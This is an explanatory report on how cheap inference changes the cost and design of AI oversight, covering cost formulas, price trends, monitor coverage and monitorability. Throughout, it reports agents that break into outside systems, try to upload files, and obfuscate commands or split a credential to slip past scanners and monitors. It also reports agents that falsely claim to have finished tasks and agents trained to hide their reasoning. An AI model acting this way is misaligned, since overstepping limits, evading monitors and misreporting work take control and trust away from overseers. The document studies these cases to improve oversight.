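# Oversight methods that become practical when AI inference is very cheap

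## What does oversight of AI systems cost, and which part of the cost is inference?

Oversight of an AI system means checking whether its output and conduct are acceptable, and stepping in when they are not. It ranges from checking whether a chatbot's answer is correct to checking whether a coding agent (a model that runs commands and edits files on its own) has tampered with the tests for its code. Developers use several methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour.

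Oversight is difficult partly because there is so much material to review. In September 2026, after its Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what its models had written and done) for signs of internet access. Reading them at one minute each would have taken a person about 4,000 working years. A first scan for features such as web addresses picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At the same pace, a person would have needed about 77 working years to read those.

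Most large-scale oversight therefore consists of models checking models, which requires inference. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, rather than training it. Developers count and price input and output in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. A monitor is a model or classifier that reads another model's reasoning, actions or output and scores them for misbehaviour. A verifier is anything that scores or accepts a candidate answer, such as a test suite for a program, a proof checker or another trained model.

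The cost of oversight depends heavily on what the monitor reads. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 paper on human supervision of agents, argues that reviewers who look only at outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors. A monitor can also read the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But the chain of thought is much longer than a final answer, and each additional token the monitor reads adds to the inference cost.

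### The bill

Suppose a company makes N checks a day, and each uses t tokens at a price of p per token. A person looks again at a fraction f of the cases, spending h hours on each at an hourly wage of w. Each check also holds up the work for d hours on average, and an hour's hold-up costs v. The daily bill is then:

C = (N × t × p) + (N × f × h × w) + (N × d × v)

Inference is the N × t × p part. The rest pays for human review and for delay.

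*The Stochastic Gap* (2026), a paper on auditing agents before deployment, uses a similar formula. It assigns one unit cost to each decision an agent makes alone and a higher one to each decision sent to a person, then adds a penalty for each mistake the agent makes alone. The formula includes the penalty because a company can always reduce its bill by sending fewer cases to people, but more errors then go undetected. A cost figure for oversight therefore means little without the miss rate, the share of bad cases that a check lets through. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that a check flags, affects the bill directly because people have to review false alarms as well as real ones.

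The overhead ratio is spending on oversight divided by spending on the work overseen. In an example with invented figures, a coding agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and writes 50,000 tokens on each, or 500 million in all. At $10 per million tokens, the work costs $5,000. A cheaper model monitors the agent by reading everything once at $1 per million tokens, which costs $500, so the overhead ratio for inference alone is 10%. The monitor flags 1% of the tasks, and a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends 15 minutes on each of those 100, which adds 25 hours of labour, or $1,500. The checks run after the tasks finish, so there is no cost from delay. Oversight therefore costs $2,000 in total, an overhead ratio of 40%, and three quarters of that spending is on wages.

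Prices for a given level of ability have been falling. If both models became ten times cheaper, the work would cost $500 a day and the monitor $50, which is still 10% of the cost of the work. The reviewers would still cost $1,500, so the full overhead ratio would rise to 310%. If the company instead kept spending $5,000 a day on the work and ran ten times as many tasks, 1,000 tasks a day would need review. Reviewing them would take 250 hours, a full day's work for more than thirty people.

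Few real overhead ratios are available. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) put the overhead of a new internal monitoring system at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", with substantial variation between workloads. The system is a cascade in which small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and escalate possible trouble to automated investigators that use much more compute. The 20% excludes the time of the safety, security and research staff whom the system pages. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say what share of its total compute is monitored, so outsiders cannot convert the ratio into a sum of money.

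The ratio depends on the design of the oversight system as well as the price of inference. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage check on chatbot conversations that is as robust as a single-stage version, with 5.4 times less computing overhead. The first stage escalates suspicious exchanges to the second instead of refusing them, so it can flag too many and still work well enough with a weak model that needs little compute.

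Oversight can also be measured in human work instead of money. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), a paper on personal agents, divides the human work of using, supervising and taking responsibility for an agent by the human work of doing the task without one. If this ratio is above 1, people would have spent less effort doing the task themselves. Lower token prices don't directly change the ratio.

### Four limits and a test

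Inference price is one of four things that can hold an oversight method back. The others are human attention, reliable ground truth and time.

Price limits oversight when more model calls would improve the result but the overseer cannot afford them. For example, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes thorough pre-release tests of agents' multi-step behaviour as too expensive for most organisations that deploy agents.

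The quality of human review can drop as its volume goes up. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five of a coding agent's actions a day with one that sends 500, and concludes that sending 500 leads to a worse outcome because the reviewer tires. That result comes from modelling on scored data, with no human subjects. The way reviewers are paid can also lower quality. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that companies often pay evaluators per example, which rewards cutting corners.

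Ground truth is a trustworthy answer to whether an output was good or bad, and without it nobody can tell whether a monitor's verdicts are right. When Anthropic tested new monitors on records of its security incidents, the ones that read the chain of thought after the fact would have missed the most serious case, because they accepted the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation. Running the same monitor on the same text ten more times would probably have produced the same verdict each time. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, so the failure seems to have come from poor judgement rather than too little spending.

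"Complementary labels" can partly substitute for ground truth on tasks that are beyond any single expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) collects them from experts who cannot pick the right answer but can rule out a wrong one. People still have to provide these labels, but with enough of them, an AI system's accuracy can be estimated without full ground truth.

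Time matters because some checks are useful only if they finish before the harm occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the command runs. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor reviewed sessions after they had ended. OpenAI's newer system falls in between. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something, and if staff cannot rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the activity. Up to an hour can therefore pass between detection and the pause, which is a long time for an agent. More money allows more checks to run in parallel, but it does little to speed up a chain of checks in which each step needs the previous step's result.

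Asking how much a method would improve if calls were free, and where it would stop improving, helps separate price from the method's other limits. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the bad transcripts it reads. If the budget covers a random tenth of the traffic, the monitor catches 8% of all bad transcripts and misses 92%. With free calls it could read everything, and the miss rate would fall to 20% but no further. Price explains the difference between 92% and 20%, while the remaining 20% has some other cause. Perhaps nobody has good examples of those cases to train a monitor on, or perhaps the transcripts do not contain the evidence. A stronger, more expensive model might catch some of them, so the test should assume free calls to the best model available, which will still miss some cases.

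### Quality per hour of human time

How much free calls are worth depends on why AI systems are hard for people to oversee. Research on this problem, called scalable oversight, often starts from an AI whose actions have subtle properties that humans are unable to understand. In a July 2024 post, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that the more central case is one where AI systems take a great many actions, and a person could eventually understand any one of them, but only by spending far more time on it than people have. In that case, oversight methods help by improving the quality of judgement people can reach per hour of their time.

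Shlegeris argues that whoever runs an AI project has to decide how much human labour to spend checking each action, and will never choose anything close to the whole project's budget. That choice determines how subtle a harmful action must be to go undetected. He also expects much of the risk to come from early powerful systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a system could take a dangerous action that an investigation using the project's whole budget would miss, but very plausible that it could take one that the actual investigation would miss. The discussion under the post gives the example of an AI that submits a change to a code base. The reviewer does not need to know the best possible fix, only to judge how good this one is and whether it introduces a vulnerability. That takes time with the code, the tests and the record of the agent's work.

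If this is right, cheap inference is very valuable, since model calls can replace some of the hours. There is early evidence for this substitution. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered exam questions, and reading questions under a time limit, with help from an unreliable chatbot. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they did unaided. This result may not hold everywhere. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, cites later studies in which human–AI teams did not reliably beat the stronger of the two partners. Much depended on the reviewer's expertise and on how the two worked together.

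In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured a related trade-off by training a model to classify text on a mix of accurate labels, at a notional $1 each, and error-prone labels from a smaller model, at 10 cents each. With $64 or less, it was best to buy only the cheap labels. With a few hundred dollars, a mixture was best, and from about $1,000 upwards it was best to buy only accurate labels. Average accuracy rose from 70% at $65, all spent on cheap labels, to 87% at $4,097, all spent on accurate ones. Cheap labels helped until the model had learned about as much as it could from them, and after that the money was better spent on accurate ones. These were simple tasks with known answers, but it is worth looking elsewhere for the same pattern, in which machine judgements give large early gains and further progress is then limited by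 ground truth.

Other researchers define the problem to include cases that no amount of human time would settle. Bowman and colleagues describe scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* treats it as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that people can give poor feedback on hard examples "even given perfect information and extended time". Shlegeris grants that such cases exist, and writes that for a subtle enough action, being unable to afford the check is no different from being unable ever to make it. The disagreement is mostly about how much of the work involves such cases. His answer depends on the systems being only a little ahead of their overseers, which becomes less plausible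 as models improve.

Experiments cannot easily settle the matter. Mallen and Belrose point out that it is impractical to evaluate an oversight technique in a domain where humans have no reliable answers. Researchers instead give tasks that experts can do to non-experts, or to people working under some handicap. Most of the evidence on oversight methods therefore comes from the kind of case Shlegeris has in mind, and may make the methods look better than they are.

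### Methods that spend many calls

The simplest way to use more inference for oversight is to have a monitor read everything an agent does instead of a sample. An ensemble combines the scores of several monitors into one verdict. In debate, two models argue opposite sides and a less capable judge decides between them. Automated red-teaming uses models to search for inputs or situations that lead another model to behave badly. Best-of-n draws n answers from a model and keeps the one that a verifier scores highest. Other checks rerun a model many times. In resampling, for example, investigators restart the model from a chosen point in a transcript, but alter the evidence it sees to test whether its actions change.

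## How fast is inference getting cheaper, and does oversight get cheaper with it?

Companies that sell access to models list a price per million tokens, with a lower rate for input than for output. These list prices have fallen, but buyers of oversight usually care more about the price at fixed capability, which is the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance at a given date. That price has fallen much faster, because a new small model can often do what only a large one could do a year earlier. The frontier price, which is the cost of using the most capable models on sale, has not fallen with it.

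### The price of a fixed score

In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published an estimate of the price of AI at a fixed level of capability. Roodman and Bye (2026) describe the method in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. The researchers took five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, hard sciences and games of skill such as chess, and worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score on each at different dates. They measure cost per question, so a model can count as cheaper either because its tokens cost less or because it needs fewer of them.

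Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) reports that the cost of inference has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost remains after a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.079), a 13-fold fall. Costs fell faster on maths problems, by 16- to 19-fold a year, and more slowly on game puzzles, by 7- to 10-fold. Coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

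Roodman and Bye's main example uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. (The date they give for o3, 31 January 2025, is actually the release date of the smaller o3-mini, so the interval may be a few months too long.)

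That example is a fall of more than 80-fold a year, far above the average. Costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new, starting at 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) and slowing to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. A monitor with last year's frontier ability should therefore get cheaper quickly, while a simple monitor that was already adequate three years ago should get cheaper more slowly.

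The rate of decline also varies widely around these averages. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). Epoch AI had earlier estimated that costs fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In August 2026, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimated that the cost per task at a given level of performance was about a thirtieth of the previous year's. None of the five benchmarks in the September study tests whether a model can spot misbehaviour, so the rate for monitors could differ.

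### Slower estimates

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds slower falls. Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, it calculates the cost of running each model on a benchmark as the number of tokens used times the lowest price at which anyone sold them. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the cost of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on a set of competition maths problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, is also about 5-fold, but it rests on 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a small rise to a 32-fold fall.

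Gundlach and colleagues also found that the rate of decline depends heavily on the level of performance. The cost fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. But the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned longer. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best available answer costs ten times as much as before.

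Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built something closer to an official price index. A statistical agency often follows the price of each product from month to month. For AI models that method showed a fall of only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because sellers rarely changed the price of a model already on sale. Improvements came through new models, which entered at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. Zhu therefore used a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality and then asks how the price of a given quality changes over time. The regression is:

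log(price) = α + β × capability + δ(month)

Capability here is a single number for each model, estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. With capability held constant, price fell by 0.51 a year in logs (the month term δ), or about 40% a year. The average list price rose slightly over the period, so the entire decline came from better models at similar prices.

This estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 10% to a 59% fall a year. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models show signs that some models had seen the questions in training. Excluding those six reduces the estimated fall to about 29% a year, with an interval that includes no fall. Half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

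Zhu could not establish whether the price of a completed task fell. The November 2026 version of the paper withdraws an earlier version's result on this. The token counts behind that result came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The central estimate is a rise or a fall depending on the method, and every interval includes zero. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, so they neither support nor contradict that study's 13-fold figure.

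### Why the measures disagree

A hypothetical market shows how such different figures can all be right. In January the only model on sale costs $10 per million tokens and scores 70% on a test. By December it still costs $10, but there are two new models. One costs $10 and scores 85%, and a smaller one costs $1 and scores 70%. An index that tracks individual models shows no change. The average list price has fallen from $10 to $7, and the price per token of a model that scores 70% has fallen by 90%. If the small model uses three times as many tokens per question as the original model, the cost of answering a question at that standard has fallen by only 70%. If the 85% model uses five times as many, an answer from the best available model costs five times what it did in January.

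| Estimate | What stays fixed | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | A benchmark score, reached as cheaply as possible | Down 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark score, among best-value models | Down 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic index | Capability per token, averaged over models on sale | Down 40% |
| Zhu, matched models | The model itself | Down 7% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier | Having the top score at the time | Up 3- to 18-fold |

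None of these is exactly the price that a monitor's operator pays. When models learn to answer in fewer tokens, the monitor's own reasoning gets shorter, but its input doesn't, because it still has to read whatever the agent wrote. Price per token at fixed capability is therefore the closest measure for the cost of reading. The operator can also choose the cheapest adequate model rather than pay the market average. In Zhu's data, the lowest price among models above the January 2025 median of capability fell by about 37% a year, and the lowest price among those above the top quartile fell by about 57%. Both declines are much smaller than 13-fold, though the period ends just before the largest price cuts of 2026 took effect.

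The choice of measure makes a large difference. A check that costs ten times too much today would become affordable in about 11 months if its price fell 13-fold a year, in about 17 months if it fell 5-fold a year, and in four and a half years if it fell 40% a year. Epoch AI has argued that high inference costs may not be a lasting burden, since the cost of reaching a given capability falls so quickly. This is reasonable at the two faster rates, but at the slowest the overseer would wait through several generations of agents.

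### The price cuts of 2026

Between June and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices repeatedly. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, gives a dated list, from which these prices come, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Date | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 June | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after cut | 30 July | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
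| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after cut | 21 August | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
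| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |

Prices fell furthest for the small models, the obvious candidates for monitoring at scale. Luna's input price dropped tenfold in under three months. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports that the newer, cheaper Luna also beats its predecessor on benchmarks. At the top of the range, input and output prices stayed at $10 and $50, but the price of a given level of capability still fell quickly. Woolf judges GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which had come out less than four weeks earlier at five times the price.

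The last column of the table, the cached input price, matters a great deal for agents. At each turn, an agent's model receives the entire conversation so far plus whatever is new. The provider can store its processing of the old part and charge a much lower rate for it. According to Woolf, cached input makes up 96% to 99% of what coding agents spend on tokens. Fable 5.1 has the same input and output prices as Fable 5, but its cached price is 75% lower, which reduces the cost of using the model by 70% to 75%.

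Caching also makes it cheaper to check an agent at every step. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each. A monitor that reads the finished transcript once reads 100,000 tokens, which costs one cent at GPT-6 Luna's input price. A monitor that rereads everything after each step reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, up to 100,000, for a total of 5.05 million. Without caching, that would cost 51 cents, about fifty times as much as the single reading. With caching, only the 100,000 new tokens are charged at the full rate, and the total is 6 cents, about six times as much as the single reading. The total with caching would have been 60 cents at Luna's June prices. These figures exclude the cost of the tokens the monitor writes.

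Caching lowers the cost of only some monitoring. Stored processing works only for the model that produced it, so a monitor running on a different model is charged the full rate for its first reading. A drop in the price of cached input also doesn't make a monitor cheaper if it reads the transcript only once, though it makes the agent being monitored much cheaper. Suppose an agent session costs $2, 97% of it for cached input, and a single-reading check on the same model costs 20 cents. If the cached price falls by 75%, the session costs about 55 cents and the check still costs 20 cents, so the cost of the check rises from 10% to 37% of the cost of the session.

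Some discounts are more useful for checks that can be delayed. In Franzen's price list, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, costs half as much outside peak hours. A monitor that reviews sessions afterward could run then, but one that must approve each action has to run whenever the actions happen.

### Subsidy and total spending

Some of these cuts may not last if sellers are pricing below cost. OpenAI says its cuts reflect real savings. After the July cuts, the company said that GPT-5.6 had helped optimise the infrastructure it runs on, and that OpenAI was passing the gains on to customers (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war*). OpenAI told Franzen that the September prices were permanent, and credited better inference and caching. Anthropic likewise said that Opus 5.5 takes less compute to serve than Opus 5.

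Competition probably played a part too. Woolf notes that without its 80% price cut, GPT-5.6 Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies make large losses, so prices are falling partly because investors are subsidising users. He expected the curve to be much flatter if it included those losses. Zhu similarly warns that "subsidised and strategic pricing" may put list prices far from cost.

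Open-weight models offer a partial check on this, because anyone can download and run them, and competition among hosts should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year with open-weight models and 5.3-fold with all models. On competition maths, the figures were 4.7-fold and 11.7-fold. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute about a threefold fall a year to better algorithms. So a large part of the decline appears to come from technical progress, which would remain if subsidies ended. Individual prices can still rise. The input price of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash doubles on 1 January 2027, from $0.75 to $1.50 per million tokens.

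List prices matter less to a developer that monitors its own agents on its own hardware. The monitor takes up computing capacity that the developer could otherwise sell or use for research, and that capacity can remain valuable while token prices fall.

Figures on what customers pay show a similar drop. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an index from the data company Silicon Data fell 54%, from a peak of $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 in October. It also reports that an index from the payments company Ramp, based on businesses' spending with OpenAI and Anthropic, fell 48% from its February peak. Both indexes also fall when customers switch to cheaper models or when more of their input comes from a cache, so they do not measure the price of a fixed capability.

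Total spending has not fallen with unit prices. Woolf reports that cost per token at Vercel, a company that routes customers' requests to many models, fell to 43% of its April level while total spending rose. Ramp's data are less clear-cut. Businesses used more tokens in August and September, but their spending was flat for two months in a row. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that spending on compute and infrastructure is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

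### What happens to the overhead ratio

If agents start to write longer transcripts, a monitor that reads their work processes more tokens too, so both token counts rise together. The inference part of the overhead ratio then depends mainly on the monitor's price per token relative to the agent's.

If an agent session costs $2 and a check costs 20 cents, the check costs 10% as much as the session. If a monitor has to be as capable as the agent to catch what it does, a company that moves to a better agent must also buy a better monitor, and it pays the frontier price for both. The ratio therefore stays at 10% whether that price rises or falls, as in the earlier coding agent example.

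If a monitor of fixed capability is enough, the company can keep spending $2 a session on ever better agents while the price of the check falls 13-fold in a year, to about 1.5 cents. The cost of the check then drops from 10% of the agent's cost to 0.8%. It would drop to 2% if the price fell 5-fold, and to 6% if it fell by Zhu's 40%. The ratio improves only because spending on the agent stays the same. A company that kept the old agent as well as the old monitor would pay about 15 cents for the session and 1.5 cents for the check, so the ratio would still be 10%.

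In an intermediate case, the monitor can be weaker than the agent, but only by a limited margin. If it can lag by one year, and prices at fixed capability fall 13-fold a year, the check costs a thirteenth as much as it would with a frontier monitor. The ratio is again 0.8%, but it doesn't keep falling, because the company has to replace the monitor as agents improve. With a permitted lag of six months, the ratio would be about 2.8%. How large a lag is safe depends on how well weaker models catch misbehavior by stronger ones, which can't be determined from price data.

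Model prices already differ enough to make the choice of monitor important. GPT-6 Luna costs exactly a hundredth as much as GPT-6 Astra for both input and output. If Luna is enough to monitor an agent running on Astra, reading everything the agent does is a minor expense. Using another copy of Astra would cost a hundred times as much, and further price cuts across the range would not close that gap.

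### More agents, more to check

Even when the ratio is low, the total bill can be large, because cheaper inference encourages people to run more agents. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Capacity will grow further. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the upper bound is nearly 2 billion with cheap models.

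Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions a day and pays 20 cents to check each one, or $2,000 a day. A year later it runs 4.6 times as many. If each check still costs 20 cents, because the monitor has to keep up with the agent, the bill is $9,200 a day. If the price of a check has fallen by 40%, the bill is about $5,500, still more than double the original. With a 5-fold fall it is $1,840, slightly less than before, and with a 13-fold fall it is about $700. The inference bill for checking falls only if the price of a check falls by a larger factor than the number of checks rises.

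Monitoring costs are harder to keep small relative to agent costs when the growth is in cheap agents rather than frontier ones. When an agent runs on a model like Luna, there may not be a much cheaper model that can understand its work. A monitor at Luna's level costs the usual share of the agent's bill, and a frontier monitor reading the same transcript could cost many times more than the work it checks.

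## Can a monitor read everything an AI agent does?

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from the coding agents its staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time, and it received everything the agent had seen and done, including its commands and chain of thought. More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The remaining 0.1% came mostly from custom or local set-ups that the system did not reach, so the price of inference does not explain the gap.

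The monitor found agents that encoded their commands to get past monitoring, called other versions of themselves to avoid restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI found no sabotage or scheming. Some transcripts the monitor found were still hard to interpret. In one, an automated process asked an agent the time hundreds of times, until the agent began replying with instructions to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, while some readers of its report interpreted it as an attempt to make the prompts stop.

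According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, as well as things they hadn't reported. This is a fairly weak test, since employees only report what they notice, and it doesn't show how well the monitor would work against an agent trying hard to avoid detection.

The 99.9% figure also covered only coding agents inside the company. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every workload in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring for all use with tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists three automated stages between the classifiers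 that watch the model's internal activity and the human responders: a reviewer model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. OpenAI tests this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which is a harder test than comparing it with staff reports.

Anthropic had a similar gap in coverage. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three break-ins. In August, staff gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed and found a fourth break-in in them. Anthropic began its search of 481 million transcripts only after this discovery, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

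At both companies, nobody had sent the missed transcripts to the monitor. Cheap inference helps indirectly, because a company that can afford to scan everything doesn't have to guess which transcripts to check. At an assumed 4 cents each, having a model review all 481 million transcripts would have cost about $19 million. Reviewing only the 9.2 million that the first scan picked out would have cost about $370,000.

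### What a monitor can learn from a transcript

A monitor that reads everything can still miss what matters. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper that OpenAI published in December 2025, measured how well a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Their score is:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of bad cases the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. A monitor with both rates at 99% scores 0.98.

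The score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is. If half of all transcripts are bad, 99% of the alerts from that last monitor will be correct. If only 1% are bad, half of its alerts will be false, even though it judges good and bad transcripts as accurately as before. A measure based on the share of correct alerts would therefore make agents that rarely misbehave look harder to monitor.

To calculate the score, the researchers needed to know what the agent had done. They built 13 evaluations, with 24 environments in total, using three methods. In the first, they changed the prompt, for example by adding a hint about the answer, and checked whether the monitor could tell that the change had influenced the agent. In the second, they used maths and physics problems that have only a few known routes to the answer, and asked the monitor which route the agent had taken. In the third, they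 used tasks whose outcome shows what the agent did. For example, if an agent passes all the tests on an impossible coding task, it must have tampered with the tests.

GPT-5 Thinking scored much higher as a monitor when it read only the chain of thought than when it read only actions and final answers, and it generally scored best with access to everything. Scores also rose as agents reasoned for longer. But monitors did very poorly at detecting when an agent had changed its moral judgement of a story to please the user. They also missed some cases in which an agent falsely claimed to have completed a task after its tools had failed. Guan and colleagues suggest that such a lie is simple enough to need no reasoning, so the chain of thought may contain no trace of it.

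They also trained models to hide their reasoning, by rewarding chains of thought that were little help in predicting what the model would do. Scores dropped sharply, mostly because the chains of thought became much shorter. Later in training, some were just a single filler word, such as "Weasel". A more expensive monitor would probably not have helped much with those.

Spending more on the monitor helps when there is something for it to read. OpenAI reports that larger models are generally better monitors, and that reasoning models monitor better when they reason for longer. Extra reasoning helped more when the monitor could see the agent's chain of thought. Cheap inference is therefore worth more to a company that can read its agents' reasoning than to one that can see only their actions.

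A company can also spend more on the agent to make it easier to monitor. OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute (the compute used in the first and largest stage of training). It found that a small model that reasons at length can roughly match a large model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. A likely reason is that a large model does more computation for each token, so more of its thinking can happen without appearing in the text. The small model uses more inference in total, and OpenAI calls this extra inference a "monitorability tax".

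The tax could easily exceed the cost of the monitor. If the large agent cost $2 a session and the small one cost $3 for equally good work, the tax would be $1, five times the 20 cents assumed earlier for a check. The check would cost more too, since the monitor would have more reasoning to read. Cheaper inference would make the tax easier to afford, but the small agent would also be slower, which OpenAI's comparison doesn't account for. OpenAI trained only one model of each size, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the result.

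Follow-up questions are a cheaper option, because a company can limit them to suspicious sessions. After an agent finished, OpenAI's researchers asked it questions such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and gave the monitor the agent's new chain of thought. The monitor's scores improved, especially for agents that had reasoned little the first time, and improved further when the researchers repeated the question. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning, since the monitor improved less when it saw only the agent's answer.

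### Can a weaker model watch a stronger one?

The cost of monitoring depends heavily on how capable the monitor has to be. AI researchers Noam Brown and Stephen McAleer disagree about this in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk Brown gave on McAleer's behalf. McAleer argues that smaller models, though easier to trust, are unlikely to keep working as monitors because agents will eventually become capable enough to outsmart them. Brown considers this a valid concern but thinks weaker models may still be able to monitor stronger ones, because monitoring is the easier task.

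OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident that provides some evidence for each view. A model that OpenAI had built to work for very long periods tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never read the whole token. McAleer expects this to happen to simple monitors. However, the model had stated, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner, so a fairly weak model that read those comments could have caught it.

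Brown's position therefore seems strongest while agents write down their plans, because the monitor then has to recognise a plan rather than reconstruct it from a series of actions. If agents learned to hide their plans, or did more of their planning internally, monitoring would be harder and McAleer's argument would be more convincing. Most of the monitorability results come from agents that were not trying to deceive the monitor, so they cannot show how large a gap in ability between agent and monitor is safe.

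McAleer proposes training monitors much harder. One model would search for behaviour that fools the monitor, and the monitor would learn from each failure. Both researchers see promise in this, but it needs ground truth to determine when the monitor has been fooled. A monitor trained this way could be very reliable on tasks with known answers but still fail on others.

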